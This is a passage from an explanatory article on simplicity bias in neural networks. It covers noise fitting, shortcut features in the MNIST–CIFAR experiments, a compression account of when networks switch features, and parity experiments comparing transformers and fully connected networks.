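Qiao and colleagues offer another explanation, that finite steps make the exact fits unstable. Boursier and Flammarion tested this by continuing one run on 8,000 examples while lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss levelled off at around 0.0815, close to the noise variance and far from zero, so large steps can't be the reason in this case.

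The role of early alignment is less certain in other networks. Theory predicts that an infinitely wide network with GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, fits the data. But the GELU network with 10,000 neurons already failed to fit 500 examples, a number the ReLU network had fitted. Switching to the Adam optimiser made little difference.

It is also unclear how the threshold grows with the input dimension d, because two values of d are too few to determine the exponent. With ten inputs, exact fits stopped at about 10,000 examples, and the network came close to least squares only at about 80,000. These are 3.3 and 27 times the 3,000 examples for five inputs, whereas d³ growth predicts a factor of 8.

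An almost linear function is a good outcome here because the true relation is linear. Similar behaviour occurred when a network of five ReLU neurons generated the labels, so the effect isn't limited to linear targets. In the V-shaped problem, however, the labels contained no noise, and the same mechanism removed a feature that the network needed.

### When the simple function is the wrong one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) provides the best-known evidence against the optimistic view. As Yunis describes the experiment, images in one class joined a handwritten 0 from MNIST to a car from CIFAR, and images in the other joined a 1 to a truck. Either half was enough to predict the class perfectly. Every network Shah and colleagues trained used only the digits, and replacing the car or truck did not change its predictions. Larger networks, regularisation,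 adversarial training and ensembles made no difference. Paren also credits the paper with showing that a preference for simple features can hurt generalisation even when those features predict the label less well than complex ones.

The likely reason is that once the network has learned to use the digits, almost no training signal is left for learning the cars and trucks. With the usual classification loss, an example's influence on training is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. Once the network is 99.99 per cent confident in the right class, that influence is 5,000 times smaller than when it was undecided between the two classes. The order of learning therefore largely determines the final solution.

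Yunis re-examined this data set in 2026 with a four-layer fully connected network. After ordinary training, swapping the digits between classes raised the error rate to almost 100 per cent, while swapping the cars and trucks had no effect. The two leading singular vectors of the first layer detected digits and carried little signal from the CIFAR half. The leading directions of a normally trained network therefore did not contain the object feature.

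To make the network use the objects, Yunis trained it repeatedly from new starting weights. After each round, he took the three leading input directions of every weight matrix and prevented all later rounds from using them. The network first used finer and finer details of the digits. It began to use the CIFAR half only when these details were no longer enough, and swapping cars and trucks then produced an error rate above 60 per cent. The training error stayed near zero throughout, but the error on new images of the same kind rose, because the digits were the better feature for such images. Relying on the digits becomes a problem only if digits and objects stop occurring together.

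The network trained with Muon did not learn the objects either. In linear networks, full-batch Muon learns strong and weak modes in parallel. If it does so here too, a network can depend entirely on the simplest feature without learning in stages. The evidence is indirect, since Yunis measured which features the network used but not whether it passed through plateaus. In the digit-and-pixel experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, the choice between SGD and Muon did change which feature the network relied on, but the difference on images with conflicting features was one of degree.

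Barring the leading directions also did not work as a general remedy. On a larger image task, Yunis compared ensembles of networks trained this way with ensembles of ordinary networks that differed only in their random initialisation. A linear classifier on their features had nearly the same accuracy on a new task, 30.4 per cent with the leading directions barred and 29.8 per cent with ordinary training.

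### How more data changes the choice of feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of N examples, a sender can first describe a predictive model, which takes L bits, and then correct its errors, which takes e extra bits per label on average. The total is

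L + N·e.

A simple model has a small L, which matters most when there are few examples. A more accurate model has a small e, which matters more as N grows. The better choice changes from model 1 to the more complex model 2 at

N = (L₂ − L₁)/(e₁ − e₂).

Suppose that three kinds of feature have the following costs.

| Feature | Bits to describe the model | Extra bits per label | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|
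| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | Fewer than 2,250 examples |
| Robust feature | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,250 to 80,000 examples |
| Complex feature of the training environments | 9,000 | 0 | More than 80,000 examples |

More data makes the model more robust up to 80,000 examples, because it exposes the weakness of the shortcut. Beyond that, the model becomes less robust as data is added, because learning a complicated peculiarity of the training environments becomes useful during training. Limiting the amount of data could therefore protect against some unreliable features.

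Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured MNIST images, where the task was to tell whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape was the robust feature and its colour was the shortcut. A strip of pixels at the edge carried one of many watermark patterns, which predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. They trained networks on data sets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one the network relied on. They then varied the number of watermarks and how noisy the features were. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually rather than suddenly, as the theory predicts.

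This is good evidence that the amount of data affects which feature a network uses, but the theory doesn't explain why a network learns some features from fewer examples than others. L is estimated by training a network on data where only one feature is informative and adding up its excess loss while it learns, so a "simple" feature is one that a network learns from few examples. Each point in the comparison also comes from a separate, finished training run, so the results concern the final solution and not the order of learning within a run.

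Networks don't always compress their data well, either. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment with 500 examples, the network fitted the noise, even though a linear function with five coefficients would have described the data far more compactly than a function that also stored the noise.

The number of training steps can matter as much as the number of examples. Paren built data sets containing one or several parities, each on its own block of bits and each agreeing with the label at a chosen rate. This design separately controls how reliable a feature is and how hard it is to find. If half the bits in a block are relevant, there are 252 possible parities in a block of 10 bits and 184,756 in a block of 20.

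Transformers were less prone to fitting noise than fully connected networks, but they had difficulty with long parities that predicted the label very well, even with many examples and training steps. Fully connected networks overfitted more but improved steadily on the hard parities as the data grew. Paren attributes the contrast to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at equal width settings, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout, two common methods for reducing overfitting.

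With a fixed number of training steps, the slowdown from extra data described earlier could keep a transformer from learning a complex feature, which is the opposite of what the compression account predicts. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, making about 320 passes over each example, larger data sets let transformers learn longer parities. But the extra data still slowed progress on parities that the network had only partly learned.
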